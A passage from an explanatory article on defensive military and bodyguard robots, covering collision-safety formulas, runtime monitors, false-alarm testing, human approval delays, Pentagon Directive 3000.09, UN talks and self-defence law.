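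The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, incorporates part of the specification but excludes military robots, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The formula is still a useful guide for battlefield robots, because soldiers walk toward a machine at the same speed as factory workers.

### When the shield has to be close

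With a direction error of 15 degrees, a shield 1.5 metres wide covers a person only from within about 1.9 metres, less than half the separation distance at full speed. But the distance depends on the robot's speed, so a designer can turn the formula round and calculate how fast the robot may approach from each distance, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does for robot arms. For the ground robot above, without a margin, the limits are:

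| Distance to the person | Person stands still | Person walks towards the robot (1.6 m/s) | Person runs towards the robot (4 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3.0 m/s (top speed) | 3.0 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 3 m | 3.0 m/s (top speed) | 2.4 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.9 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.9 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

The walking limit barely delays a robot that drives up to a casualty and stops 2 metres away. It has to brake there anyway, and braking slightly earlier adds less than a tenth of a second. The limits in the running column are harder to meet, because soldiers who take cover behind the robot run towards it. The robot has to be almost stationary by the time they are a metre away, so it must finish positioning itself before they get that close.

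The table also shows that a robot one metre from people can drive more than twice as fast if they know where it will go and stay put than if they might walk into its path. A warning tone, a marked strip beside the vehicle or a practised drill could allow some of that increase, but it is doubtful how far designers can rely on people to respond as expected. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) recorded how nine people followed a four-legged robot while holding its harness. A model fitted to each person predicted their movements with 30 per cent less error than one model for everybody. These people were walking calmly, and people under fire may be harder to predict.

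The formula counts only speed towards the person, so a robot driving alongside a running soldier stays within the limit until the soldier turns towards it. By then the robot may be too close to stop.

The factory specification's second method permits contact but limits its force. The permitted speed then depends on the robot's mass and shape. Hartmann and colleagues list rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft coverings as ways to reduce the risk. The 2025 standard requires measurements of the actual forces and pressures.

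This suits a light robot much better than an armoured one. If a 900-kilogram vehicle moving at 0.5 metres per second pins someone against a wall, and its padding compresses by 5 centimetres, the average force is about 2,250 newtons, roughly the weight of a 230-kilogram load. For an 85-kilogram humanoid with the same speed and padding, it is about 210 newtons. Because armour is heavy, a shielding vehicle has to rely mostly on moving slowly near people and following a path they can predict to keep them safe.

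### A monitor that can overrule the controller

A neural network that has learned to dodge contains far too many numbers for anyone to check its behaviour by reading them. Designers can instead put a runtime monitor between the network and the motors. This is a simple, separately checked program that overrides the main controller when a safety limit is about to be broken. In every control cycle it goes through the same steps:

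1. It reads the robot's speed and the distances to the people around it.
2. It takes the command that the main controller wants to send to the motors.
3. It calculates whether the robot could still stop in time after following this command for one cycle.
4. If so, it passes the command on unchanged.
5. If not, it replaces the command and records that it did so.

Suppose the robot is driving at 2 metres per second, 2.5 metres from a walking person, and the network commands full speed. The monitor would hold the robot at about 2 metres per second, the maximum for that separation distance.

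*CN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) describes replacing an unsafe command either by switching to a different controller or by calculating the smallest change that makes the command safe. Switching to full braking is easy to check, but it may leave the robot and the people behind it in the line of fire. A small correction preserves more of the reaction but requires more complicated software.

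The monitor can also discard old commands. If commands expire after half a second, a soldier can release the parking brake a minute after an alarm without setting off the sprint that the brake had blocked.

A monitor can't protect a person whom its sensors miss. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of turning laser scans into a map of occupied ground while a ball rolled past a robot. A common method, which builds up confidence in each square over several scans, marked only 25 per cent of the squares the ball occupied. Their own method, which also considers neighbouring squares, marked 98 per cent. With the common map, even a faultless monitor would have let the robot drive into most of the squares the ball occupied. A separate short-range sensor at track height would give the monitor another chance to detect a soldier lying beside the vehicle.

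### Control barrier functions

Many recent monitors calculate the smallest safe correction with a control barrier function. This is a formula that gives the robot's safety margin as a single number h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The basic inequality is

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a constant that the designer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it is allowed to shrink, and at zero it must not shrink at all.

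Let h be the distance to a person minus half a metre, and let α be 1 per second. At 2.5 metres from the person, h is 2 metres, so the gap may close at up to 2 metres per second, while at 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second from 1.5 metres away, the gap may close at only 1 metre per second, so the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres per second. The monitor looks for the command closest to the original that satisfies the inequality. Driving sideways hardly changes the distance, so the robot can often continue its dodge in a slightly different direction.

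However, distance alone is a poor safety margin for a heavy robot. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) points out that a robot can be some way from an obstacle and already unable to avoid it because of its speed or the direction it faces. Calculating the true margin takes too long to repeat for every new situation, so recent work trains a neural network to estimate it beforehand.

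*VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) uses a neural network that nobody can check by reading, but limits the harm it can do. The method starts from the simple distance margin, and the network can only subtract from it. However wrong the network is, it can't rate a position as safe if the distance rule forbids it. It can still underestimate how early the robot has to brake. In simulations of a wheeled robot and a moving obstacle, 0.16 per cent of the situations that the network rated as safe ended in a violation, and the robot could have avoided a violation in 2.4 per cent of those it rated as unsafe.

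The mathematics guarantees safety only if the robot moves as the model predicts and a permitted command exists. A soldier who steps out from behind a wall can instantly make a safe situation unsafe. If people approach from both sides, there may be no command that satisfies the inequality for everyone. The monitor in VertexCBF then allows a small violation so that it always has a command to send. Real monitors also check at intervals, and between checks they may treat a moving neighbour as stationary. For this reason, *Can I join you?* (2026), which uses such a filter on groups of humanoids, calls it a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions.

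### Tests on real robots

In the most relevant test, from VertexCBF, one or two pedestrians deliberately cut across the path of a wheeled robot, and it avoided them in all ten trials. In the trial shown in detail, the safety margin fell slightly below zero as the people passed. VertexCBF attributes this to slipping tyres, motors that responded differently from the model, and late and noisy sensor data. Nobody was hit, because the researchers had made the robot and the pedestrians a few centimetres larger in training than in reality. A few centimetres would probably not be enough for a loaded vehicle on mud.

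Yamaguchi and colleagues rolled balls at a four-legged robot and a humanoid, both with onboard laser scanners. They compared a filter that plans a short path ahead, a filter that corrects each command immediately, and both filters in series.

| Test | Planning filter alone | Immediate filter alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs, one ball at 1.0 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Four legs, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
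| Four legs, two balls at 1.0 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Four legs, three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Humanoid, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The planning filter updated too slowly, and the immediate filter tended to make the robot back away from a ball until the ball caught up. The two filters did well together, but the fastest ball was slower than the walking speed assumed in the factory formula. The robots also avoided a dog, a pedestrian and an approaching person in demonstrations that did not include a success count.

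How a robot dodges also affects how much room it needs. In *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025), the same two types of robot turned their narrow side towards an approaching ball so that they didn't have to move as far sideways. A robot among soldiers could save space this way, unless it is holding a shield that has to keep facing the attacker.

Kim and colleagues' guide robot must protect a person as well as itself. Before each step, the software predicts where both will be and blocks the step if an obstacle lies in the area they would sweep through. In simulation with perfect sensors, adding this filter to a trained controller cut collisions from 8.2 to 1.4 per run. With realistic sensor noise, it cut them only from 4.0 to 3.2. Training the controller together with the filter cut collisions to 1.5 in the best case, but in another case they rose to 4.1, slightly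 more than with no filter. A safety filter can therefore lose most of its benefit when the sensors are poor, as they often will be in smoke and dust.

### Small reactions first

A robot's reaction can have levels between doing nothing and sprinting. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement in factories, which has three zones: the robot runs at full speed, slows down, then stops as a person comes closer. A robot under fire can base its response on the strength of the evidence instead of distance, as in the earlier example where it stops at the flash and opens its armour only at the bang.

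The small reaction causes little disruption, is easy to undo and prepares for the large one. When a camera picks up a speck that may be a drone 100 metres away, the robot can stop and warn the people around it. If the speck turns out two seconds later to be a drone on a collision course, now 50 metres away, people have had two seconds to step clear and the robot has two seconds left to move.

Each step needs two thresholds, one to start it and a lower one to reverse it. Suppose the armour opens when the estimated chance of an attack rises above 20 per cent. If it also closed below 20 per cent, an estimate that wavered around that value would make the panels swing back and forth beside people's heads. The robot should close them only when the estimate has stayed below, say, 5 per cent for half a minute. Yamaguchi and colleagues also use two thresholds in their map, where a square is marked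 occupied above one confidence level and free again only below a lower one.

After reacting, the robot has to return to its resting state. This is the only movement without time pressure, so the robot can announce it, wait for a soldier's permission and move slowly. Someone may be leaning on the panel or lying where the robot used to stand. In the real-robot trials of *Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion*, the robot finished its dodges an average of 1.2 metres from its starting point. A robot that drove back automatically would move through the same group of people a second time.

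The training for those dodges favoured moving in uncertain cases, and only 5 per cent of the simulated objects were stationary or off target. A separate program that engineers have tuned using data from ordinary days should therefore control whether a large reaction starts.

### How many quiet hours are enough?

If false reactions occur at random with an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is

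e^(−λ × n)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when λ × n is about 3. After n hours without a false reaction, testers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. To claim fewer than one false reaction per 1,000 hours, they need about 3,000 such hours. Ten robots, each running ten hours a day, would reach that total in a month. One false reaction in that time raises the required hours by almost 60 per cent.

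In the quiet area from the earlier base-rate example, the robot could have at most one false reaction per 4,700 hours if nine out of ten reactions were to be correct. Proving that it meets this limit would take about 14,000 hours of testing without a false reaction.

A few trials prove little. If a robot encounters pedestrians ten times without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Missed attacks must be counted separately, because hours without attacks can't show whether the robot would miss one. A robot has to detect 59 staged attacks of one kind in a row to show that it detects more than 95 per cent of attacks of that kind.

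The rule also works only if the test hours are a fair sample of later use. Hours in a silent garage don't count for a robot that will drive through a town, and a software update can in principle invalidate all earlier hours.

### Simulation, blanks and recordings

Simulation is the only acceptable way to test the worst cases thousands of times, such as a robot sprinting while people lie beside its tracks, and it can repeat a situation exactly. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) ran 100 simulated trials for each combination of controller, safety filter and scene, with the same starting points and human movements each time, so differences in the results came from the software. But simulated tests miss any problem that the simulator's programmers didn't include, such as the slipping tyres in VertexCBF.

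Blank cartridges produce a real flash and bang, and let testers watch how soldiers move when the robot reacts. But blanks fire no bullet, so testing a detector that triggers only after a bullet's supersonic crack requires live fire past an unmanned robot, with dummies in place of soldiers.

Because attacks are rare and test ranges are silent, recorded battle sound is useful for testing. Engineers can feed hundreds of hours of engines, outgoing artillery and friendly rifle fire into the detection software, and repeat the test after every update. Playing the same 100 hours ten times still counts as only 100 hours under the 3/n rule. The recordings should come from the robot's own microphones, because another vehicle makes different noise.

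Even a well-measured rate of false reactions can change in a new place. For example, a detector that mistakes one slammed door in 10,000 for a shot would cause one false reaction per 1,000 hours at a base where ten doors slam every hour. In a street with 100 slams an hour, the same detector would cause one per 100 hours.

A unit that arrives somewhere new could therefore test the robot without putting anyone at risk by leaving the detector on and the motors disconnected for the first few weeks, while the robot records what it would have done. If there were no false alarms in 300 hours, the false-alarm rate there would probably be below one per 100 hours.

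### What a test report should contain

A single success rate isn't enough to evaluate a robot. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* reports the share of runs that reached the goal separately from the share without a collision, so a robot can't score well on both by standing still. It also reports the distance kept from obstacles and the cause of each failure. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard for industrial robots requires the handbook to state response times and stopping distances.

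The following list is the author's own synthesis of these practices and the calculations above, and not an official format.

| Figure | How to state it |
|---|---|
| False reactions | Number and hours switched on, separately for each place, with the 95% upper limit |
| Harmless events | How many of each type occurred or were played, and how many set off a reaction |
| Missed attacks | Staged attacks of each type and distance, and how many the robot missed |
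| Direction error | The average and the worst 5% of cases, on a moving robot |
| Delay | From the first sign of the attack to the first movement and to the finished reaction, including the slowest 5% |
| Stopping distance | Fully loaded, at top speed, on the most slippery ground permitted |
| People nearby | The closest approach to a standing, running and lying person or dummy, and the force of any contact |
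| Monitor | How often it overruled the controller, and how often it found no permitted command |
| Failures | What the robot did when a sensor, the radio link or the monitor itself stopped working |
| Conditions | Software version, thresholds, weather, ground and background noise |

The first row might read: "No false reactions in 400 hours on gravel roads near one base; upper limit one per 133 hours." A buyer who needs no more than one false reaction per 1,000 hours in a city can see that most of the testing remains.

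## How much control should a human keep, and what do the rules require?

A driver who expects to brake typically needs about 0.7 seconds to reach the pedal, and a surprised driver about 1.5 seconds, according to psychologist Marc Green's 2000 review of experiments on drivers. These times are a reasonable guide to how fast someone can press a button when a robot reports an attack, if the person already knows what the report means.

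Controlling a robot remotely also adds delay. With the earlier delays of 0.2 seconds for the picture and 0.1 for the command, an alert operator's decision reaches the robot after 1.0 second and a surprised operator's after 1.8. A geostationary satellite, about 35,800 kilometres up, adds almost half a second, because the picture and the command must each travel up and down. Terrain can also cut the link. The U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* describes a trial in which soldiers controlled converted troop carriers from up to 2 kilometres away but struggled to reach that distance in dense forest.

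### Can a human act in time?

In the earlier drone example, the robot had three seconds left after confirming the track, enough to drive 7.5 metres. If it first waits for a surprised remote operator to approve the dodge, it has 1.2 seconds left and can drive 2.1 metres. With an alert operator, it can drive 4.5 metres. If the sensors detect the drone at 50 metres instead of 100, even an alert operator's approval arrives at the moment of impact.

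Supervision avoids this delay, but the human then has to stop a mistake in time. The next table shows how far a robot drives before the stop command takes effect, assuming it accelerates and brakes at 3 metres per second squared and has a top speed of 3 metres per second.

| Who stops the robot | Delay | Distance driven by then | Distance when it stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert soldier beside it | 0.7 s | 0.7 m | 1.5 m |
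| Alert remote operator | 1.0 s | 1.5 m | 3.0 m |
| Surprised soldier beside it | 1.5 s | 3.0 m | 4.5 m |
| Surprised remote operator | 1.8 s | 3.9 m | 5.4 m |

None of them would save a person standing one metre in front of the robot. During a dodge, the runtime monitor has to protect bystanders. The human's real decision is whether to switch on the automatic mode beforehand.

A drive to cover gives the operator more time to intervene. The route to the ditch in the earlier example takes 7.2 seconds, so even a surprised remote operator can redirect the robot with more than five seconds of driving left. But if the robot had to wait for approval before moving, it would stand in the shooter's view for another 1.8 seconds, which doubles its exposure on that route.

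Driving 5 metres to shield a person takes about 2.7 seconds. The robot starts braking after 1.7 seconds, so a surprised remote operator who presses stop at 1.8 seconds is too late to make a difference. An alert soldier next to the robot could still stop it after 1.5 metres. If the robot had to wait for a surprised remote operator's approval, the manoeuvre would take 4.5 seconds, and someone firing an aimed shot every two seconds would get one more shot than without the wait.

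| Reaction | Human approves each time | Human watches and can stop it | Human authorises it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge | Usually too late | The dodge is usually over before the stop takes effect | Uses all the available time |
| Drive to cover | Possible, with more time under fire | Works for most of the drive | Fast, but nobody checks the destination |
| Move in front of a person | Possible, but the person waits unprotected | Works mainly for someone beside the robot | Fast, if the person expects it and stays put |

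A designer can also have the robot ask for approval earlier, while the human still has time to decide. When the camera finds a speck that may be a drone, the robot could ask the operator whether to treat it as hostile. If the operator agrees, the robot may dodge that one object at any moment in the next ten seconds. The operator judges the threat, which takes a second or two, and the robot times the dodge.

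### What would the human know?

An operator approving a dodge has a narrow view that may be enough to identify the drone but probably won't show a medic kneeling behind the robot. A soldier beside the robot would know about the medic but might not have noticed the drone. Neither knows enough to decide well, and they have no time to talk.

When a robot drives to cover, its remote operator may have information that the robot lacks. The operator may have heard that a nearby ditch is mined, or that another unit has just moved into the building the robot is heading for. This is a good reason to let the robot start moving on its own but keep a human able to redirect it.

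The soldier a robot moves to shield is often the person who best knows whether they are about to run, in which direction, and whether the shots came from their own side. A designer could therefore give each soldier a small transmitter with a switch, and have the robot approach only people who have switched theirs on. A casualty may be unable to do so, in which case a medic would have to decide. The robot could also use the signal to locate the soldier, but an enemy with the right receiver might be able to do the same.

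### Who answers for a mistake?

Pentagon policy requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war and safety rules, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Unarmed robots need a similar rule, and responsibility should lie with whoever had the time and information to prevent the mistake.

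The supervisor is rarely the person most responsible for a wrong dodge. A commander who was told to expect one false alarm every 50 hours and still switched the mode on while soldiers were loading the robot has much more to explain, as does a manufacturer that reported only the detection rate. The supervisor bears more responsibility when the robot wrongly drives to cover, because there were several seconds in which to redirect it. If a robot hits the person it was meant to shield, an inquiry would have to ask who authorised the approach, whether that person could see the path, and whether the soldier knew that the robot might come.

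If an operator has one second to judge a blurred picture before pressing an approval button, most of the judgement comes from the detector. The button press alone should therefore not count as proof of human control. The robot should also record what it showed the operator, for how long, and how the operator answered.

### How people respond to alarms and robots

Approval helps only if the human can tell real alarms from false ones, and people are easily led to trust false alarms or dismiss real ones. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would follow a robot when they didn't need to. A robot led each of 26 people to a room, making obvious navigation errors on the way for half of them. Then artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot, although they could have left through the door they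 had come in by.

The experiment took place in an office building, and the participants may have trusted the experimenters to keep them safe. Still, the result suggests that soldiers under fire might gather behind an armour panel because the robot has opened it, even if they have previously seen the robot turn the wrong way.

Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, so those with mostly false alarms ignored most of them.

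The same habit would make the robot in the quiet area miss most attacks, because only 9 per cent of its alarms are real. If the operator approved 9 per cent of alarms without being able to tell real ones from false ones, the robot would react to about 0.2 of the 2 attacks in 1,000 hours instead of 1.9. However, 9 per cent is below the range that Bliss and colleagues tested, and their participants risked only points in an experiment.

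Professionals don't always behave this way. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined about 500 collision alerts at American air traffic control centres. Almost half were false, but controllers did not respond less where false alerts were more common. They could see the aircraft on their screens and had often noticed the conflict before the alert. A robot's operator would be in a similar position only if they had a good view of its surroundings that didn't depend on the detector.

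The US Army studied what a robot should show people as part of Autonomous Squad Member, a project on a robot that would move with an infantry squad. In 2017, Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues had 60 people monitor a simulated version while also looking for threats. The study compared four displays. The first showed what the robot was doing, the second added its reasons, the third also gave the outcome it predicted, and the fourth also showed how uncertain it was. People with the fuller displays understood the robot better and trusted it more, without reporting a higher workload.

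More trust helps only if the robot is reliable. The participants also had time to read the display, which nobody has during a dodge. The method would suit a drive to cover, where a supervisor could see "shots from the east, going to the ditch, 7 seconds" and object. A light that points toward the suspected attack might serve the same purpose for soldiers beside the robot who can't look at a screen.

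Army researchers had also asked soldiers what they would want from such a robot. All 12 junior soldiers wanted it to detect shots and report the shooter's position. Eleven thought the robot was a good idea, but they would not trust it to fire without a human. Six sergeants with more experience were more sceptical. They would not trust the robot to move and think entirely on its own, so their objection went beyond weapons. The group was very small and the robot was imagined, but sergeants like these would decide whether a squad leaves an automatic mode on.

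### The Fort Knox exercise

On 15 October 2026, DARPA tested four uncrewed vehicles at Fort Knox in Kentucky. US European Command had asked whether such vehicles could drive ahead of American troops and find the enemy, according to *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026). The vehicles came from RACER, a programme for off-road driving software. The programme aims to at least match the speed of a human driver, according to DARPA's *RACER*. In January 2026, DARPA reported that the vehicles had crossed complex terrain without human intervention.

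The exercise began with a simulated tip from satellite images. The operator gave the vehicles their task, and one drove up a hill while three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target, stopped and waited for orders. Two others came forward to cover it, and a simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away.

DARPA left the decision to use force to a human. Technical adviser Jason Gregory said that all movement and detection was autonomous, but that the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," according to a DARPA post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, citing an Army article, reports that the operator received a cropped image of what the vehicle had found for each detection.

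The lead vehicle's stop is the closest thing in the exercise to an automatic reaction, because a detection changed its movement without anyone having to approve it. But the vehicle had found a target and was not under attack, and none of the accounts describes infantry walking beside it. Letting a vehicle control its own movement is much easier to justify when nobody is nearby than when it is in the middle of a squad.

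The operator also set limits beforehand by marking a grid over a corridor the vehicles could use. An operator could use a similar grid to authorise automatic reactions, for example by permitting a sprint on open ground, only a stop on the road, and no movement near the aid station. According to OKdiario, the Army published no figures on hits, misses or response times, so the exercise can't show how well the operator's check worked. DARPA planned another test with soldiers for December.

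Earlier DARPA experiments gave squads a similar role. DARPA (2019) reported that robots scouted ahead and watched the flanks, and soldiers could act on the robots' findings or change the search area with a few taps on a handheld device. That is fast enough for reconnaissance, but too slow for responding to a drone two seconds away.

The number of robots per operator also matters, because an ambush produces many requests at once. DARPA is looking for ways to let a few people direct many more machines, according to Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026). If four robots come under fire together and the operator needs 1.5 seconds for each, the last one waits 6 seconds for an answer. With 20 robots, the last one waits 30 seconds. An arrangement that works in quiet hours can therefore fail in an ambush.

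### When is it worth asking?

Supporters of automatic protection can point out that the person under fire bears the risk of waiting for human approval. If the enemy jams the link, that approval may not arrive during the attacks it was meant for. If the ground around the robot is empty, a needless dodge harms nobody.

Supporters of human approval can answer that most alarms in a quiet area are false, and that a human may know the bang was an outgoing mortar. Software errors also repeat across robots, so twenty robots with the same update may all mistake the same firework for an attack and move at once, which twenty soldiers probably would not do.

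The points from the earlier threshold example show where each side is right. A needless shield deployment loses 50 points and a useful one gains 200, while a needless stop loses 1 and a useful one gains 20. The detector recognises 95 per cent of attacks and raises 20 false alarms in 1,000 hours. Suppose a human operator approves 90 per cent of the real alarms and 30 per cent of the false ones, and waiting for approval halves the benefit of each reaction.

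| Reaction and attacks in 1,000 hours | Automatic | With approval | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, 2 attacks | +18 | +11 | 0 |
| Shield, 2 attacks | −620 | −129 | 0 |
| Shield, 5 attacks | −50 | +128 | 0 |
| Shield, 200 attacks | +37,000 | +16,800 | 0 |

Requiring human approval is the best option for the shield only when there are 4 to 6 attacks in 1,000 hours. Below that range, the shield does more harm than good even with a human check. Above it, the delay does more harm than the check prevents. The range widens if the operator is quicker or better at spotting false alarms. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on facts that an army could measure, such as how often attacks occur, how many people stand close to the robot, and whether the operator has any information that the detector lacks.

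One argument for asking is that a soldier may reasonably object to a machine taking risks with their body without their consent, even if doing so lowers the average number of injuries. Getting consent before the patrol partly answers this objection, since the soldier can then learn what the robot will do and keep out of its way, but it doesn't help a civilian who is in the street.

### Directive 3000.09

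The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Department of Defense says part of its purpose is to set guidelines "to minimize the probability and consequences" of failures. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon.

The directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". An unarmed robot that only moves falls outside the directive. The Pentagon must still follow its general safety rules, but it can field a 900-kilogram robot that moves fast by itself among soldiers without the review it requires for an autonomous gun.

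This changes if someone mounts a machine gun on the robot, since the directive covers armed platforms even when a person drives them. Pushing people is a harder case. Because the directive covers non-lethal force, a robot that picks out an attacker and shoves him away is arguably selecting and engaging a target. A robot that only stands in the attacker's path is not doing this, although he might run into it.

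The directive normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts weapons that an operator supervises and that protect crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects such as missiles and not people. The 2023 revision extended this exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, so a ground robot that shoots down an FPV drone under supervision could qualify.

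An operator who supervises such a weapon must be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The same test is useful for movement, and the stopping distances above show that a fast dodge near people would fail it. The exemption supports automatic reactions in principle, because it is based on the premise that some attacks leave no time for approval. But it covers force against incoming objects, not a robot driving towards a person to shield them.

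On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. While the update was pending, Just Security warned that people routinely confuse the directive's categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when armies use the weapons.

Congress may put part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and human responsibility "over the use of force". This wording also does not cover a robot that only moves.

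### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a result. Their expert group had to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. In March of that year, the Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote that international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Some governments and campaign groups want a ban or binding rules, mainly for ethical reasons.

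The talks concern weapons that kill, whatever definition the participants choose. A robot that carries only armour would fall outside an agreement unless the agreement also covered the software the robot shares with armed machines. The detector used to turn a shield can also be used to aim a gun, which an army could add later. A buyer who wants the robot to stay defensive would have to write that into the contract or the unit's orders.

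### Rules for civilian bodyguard robots

A robot sold to guard a private client, the use Unitree's video suggests, would be subject to ordinary product and safety law. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) point out in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* that no single agency in the United States regulates ground robots in public, and that state and local governments control their own roads and pavements. A robot allowed to accompany its client in one city might therefore be illegal on the pavements of another.

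A bodyguard robot spends most of its time in public among strangers who have no training and did not choose to be near it. International standards cover robots in factories, services and personal care, but Zhu and colleagues found that these standards do not address such people. The transparency standard from IEEE, an engineers' association, mentions the general public, but only in connection with data privacy.

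The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess and reduce the dangers of their machines. An outside body must assess any safety function whose behaviour keeps changing through machine learning. The regulation excludes machines built specially for the military or the police, so it would cover a private bodyguard robot but not an army's shielding robot.

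### When a frightened person fights back

Someone who sees a heavy robot rushing towards them may hit it, and American law may treat that as self-defence. Zhu and colleagues explain that self-defence generally requires a reasonable belief that physical harm is imminent and a response in proportion to the threat. The belief can be wrong, for example because the robot was programmed to stop half a metre away, as long as a reasonable person with the same information would have felt threatened.

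Force used in self-defence against a robot is easily proportionate, because a robot is property and has no right to defend itself. A person may not use lethal force in response to a mild shove from another human, but could destroy a robot over a lesser threat. The remaining dispute is about what counts as reasonable. Zhu and colleagues argue that courts should hold people who face a robot to a less demanding standard, because most people can't yet interpret a robot's behaviour.

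The paper illustrates the difference with an old American case, *Rowe v. United States*. Rowe kicked a man and then stepped back, and the man attacked him with a knife. The court found that stepping back had restored Rowe's right to self-defence, because people understand it as a sign that someone is leaving a fight. Robots have no such recognised sign. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a legged robot bumps into a pedestrian at a blind corner and sits down, which its designers consider safe. The pedestrian finds this so strange that they feel threatened.

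In another, a robot quietly follows a person walking home at night, keeps a polite distance and then speeds up to overtake. Every movement follows normal rules for avoiding people, yet the walker has good reason to be afraid. A robot's usual caution can even be part of the problem. In an experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, possibly because they noticed it sooner, but trusted a human more when the human approached slowly.

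Explanations can't do much in such moments. The robot could record its reasons for a later inquiry, but the passer-by will be gone by then. A spoken warning may be lost in traffic noise or reach someone who doesn't speak the language. Zhu and colleagues have more hope for legibility, meaning movements and signals that show what the robot is about to do, as a car's indicator does. They recommend that companies state publicly that a person's safety always comes before the robot's. They also recommend that researchers look for robot behaviour that people understand consistently and study how attitudes differ between groups, and that standards bodies write rules for encounters with untrained strangers.

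The paper, written by two engineers and a computer scientist, bases its argument on hypothetical cases and reports no court ruling on a ground robot. Self-defence law also differs between states, and some require a person to retreat first if they can. Different law applies to soldiers in combat.

An automatic reaction to attacks adds a danger that the scenarios leave out. If a frightened passer-by hits a bodyguard robot, the robot may classify the blow as an attack and lunge between the passer-by and the client. The passer-by then sees the robot coming closer after being hit, which makes further force look more reasonable. Backing away slowly would be closest to Rowe's step, but the robot would then be leaving its client.

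Zhu and colleagues leave the case of a robot defending someone else for later work, but they expect its legal justification to be much narrower than a person's. If a human bodyguard tackles a client's friend who runs up holding a dark object, the guard can argue that he honestly and reasonably believed it was a gun. A robot has no belief for a court to examine, so its owner or manufacturer would have to justify the decision to let it tackle anyone at all.
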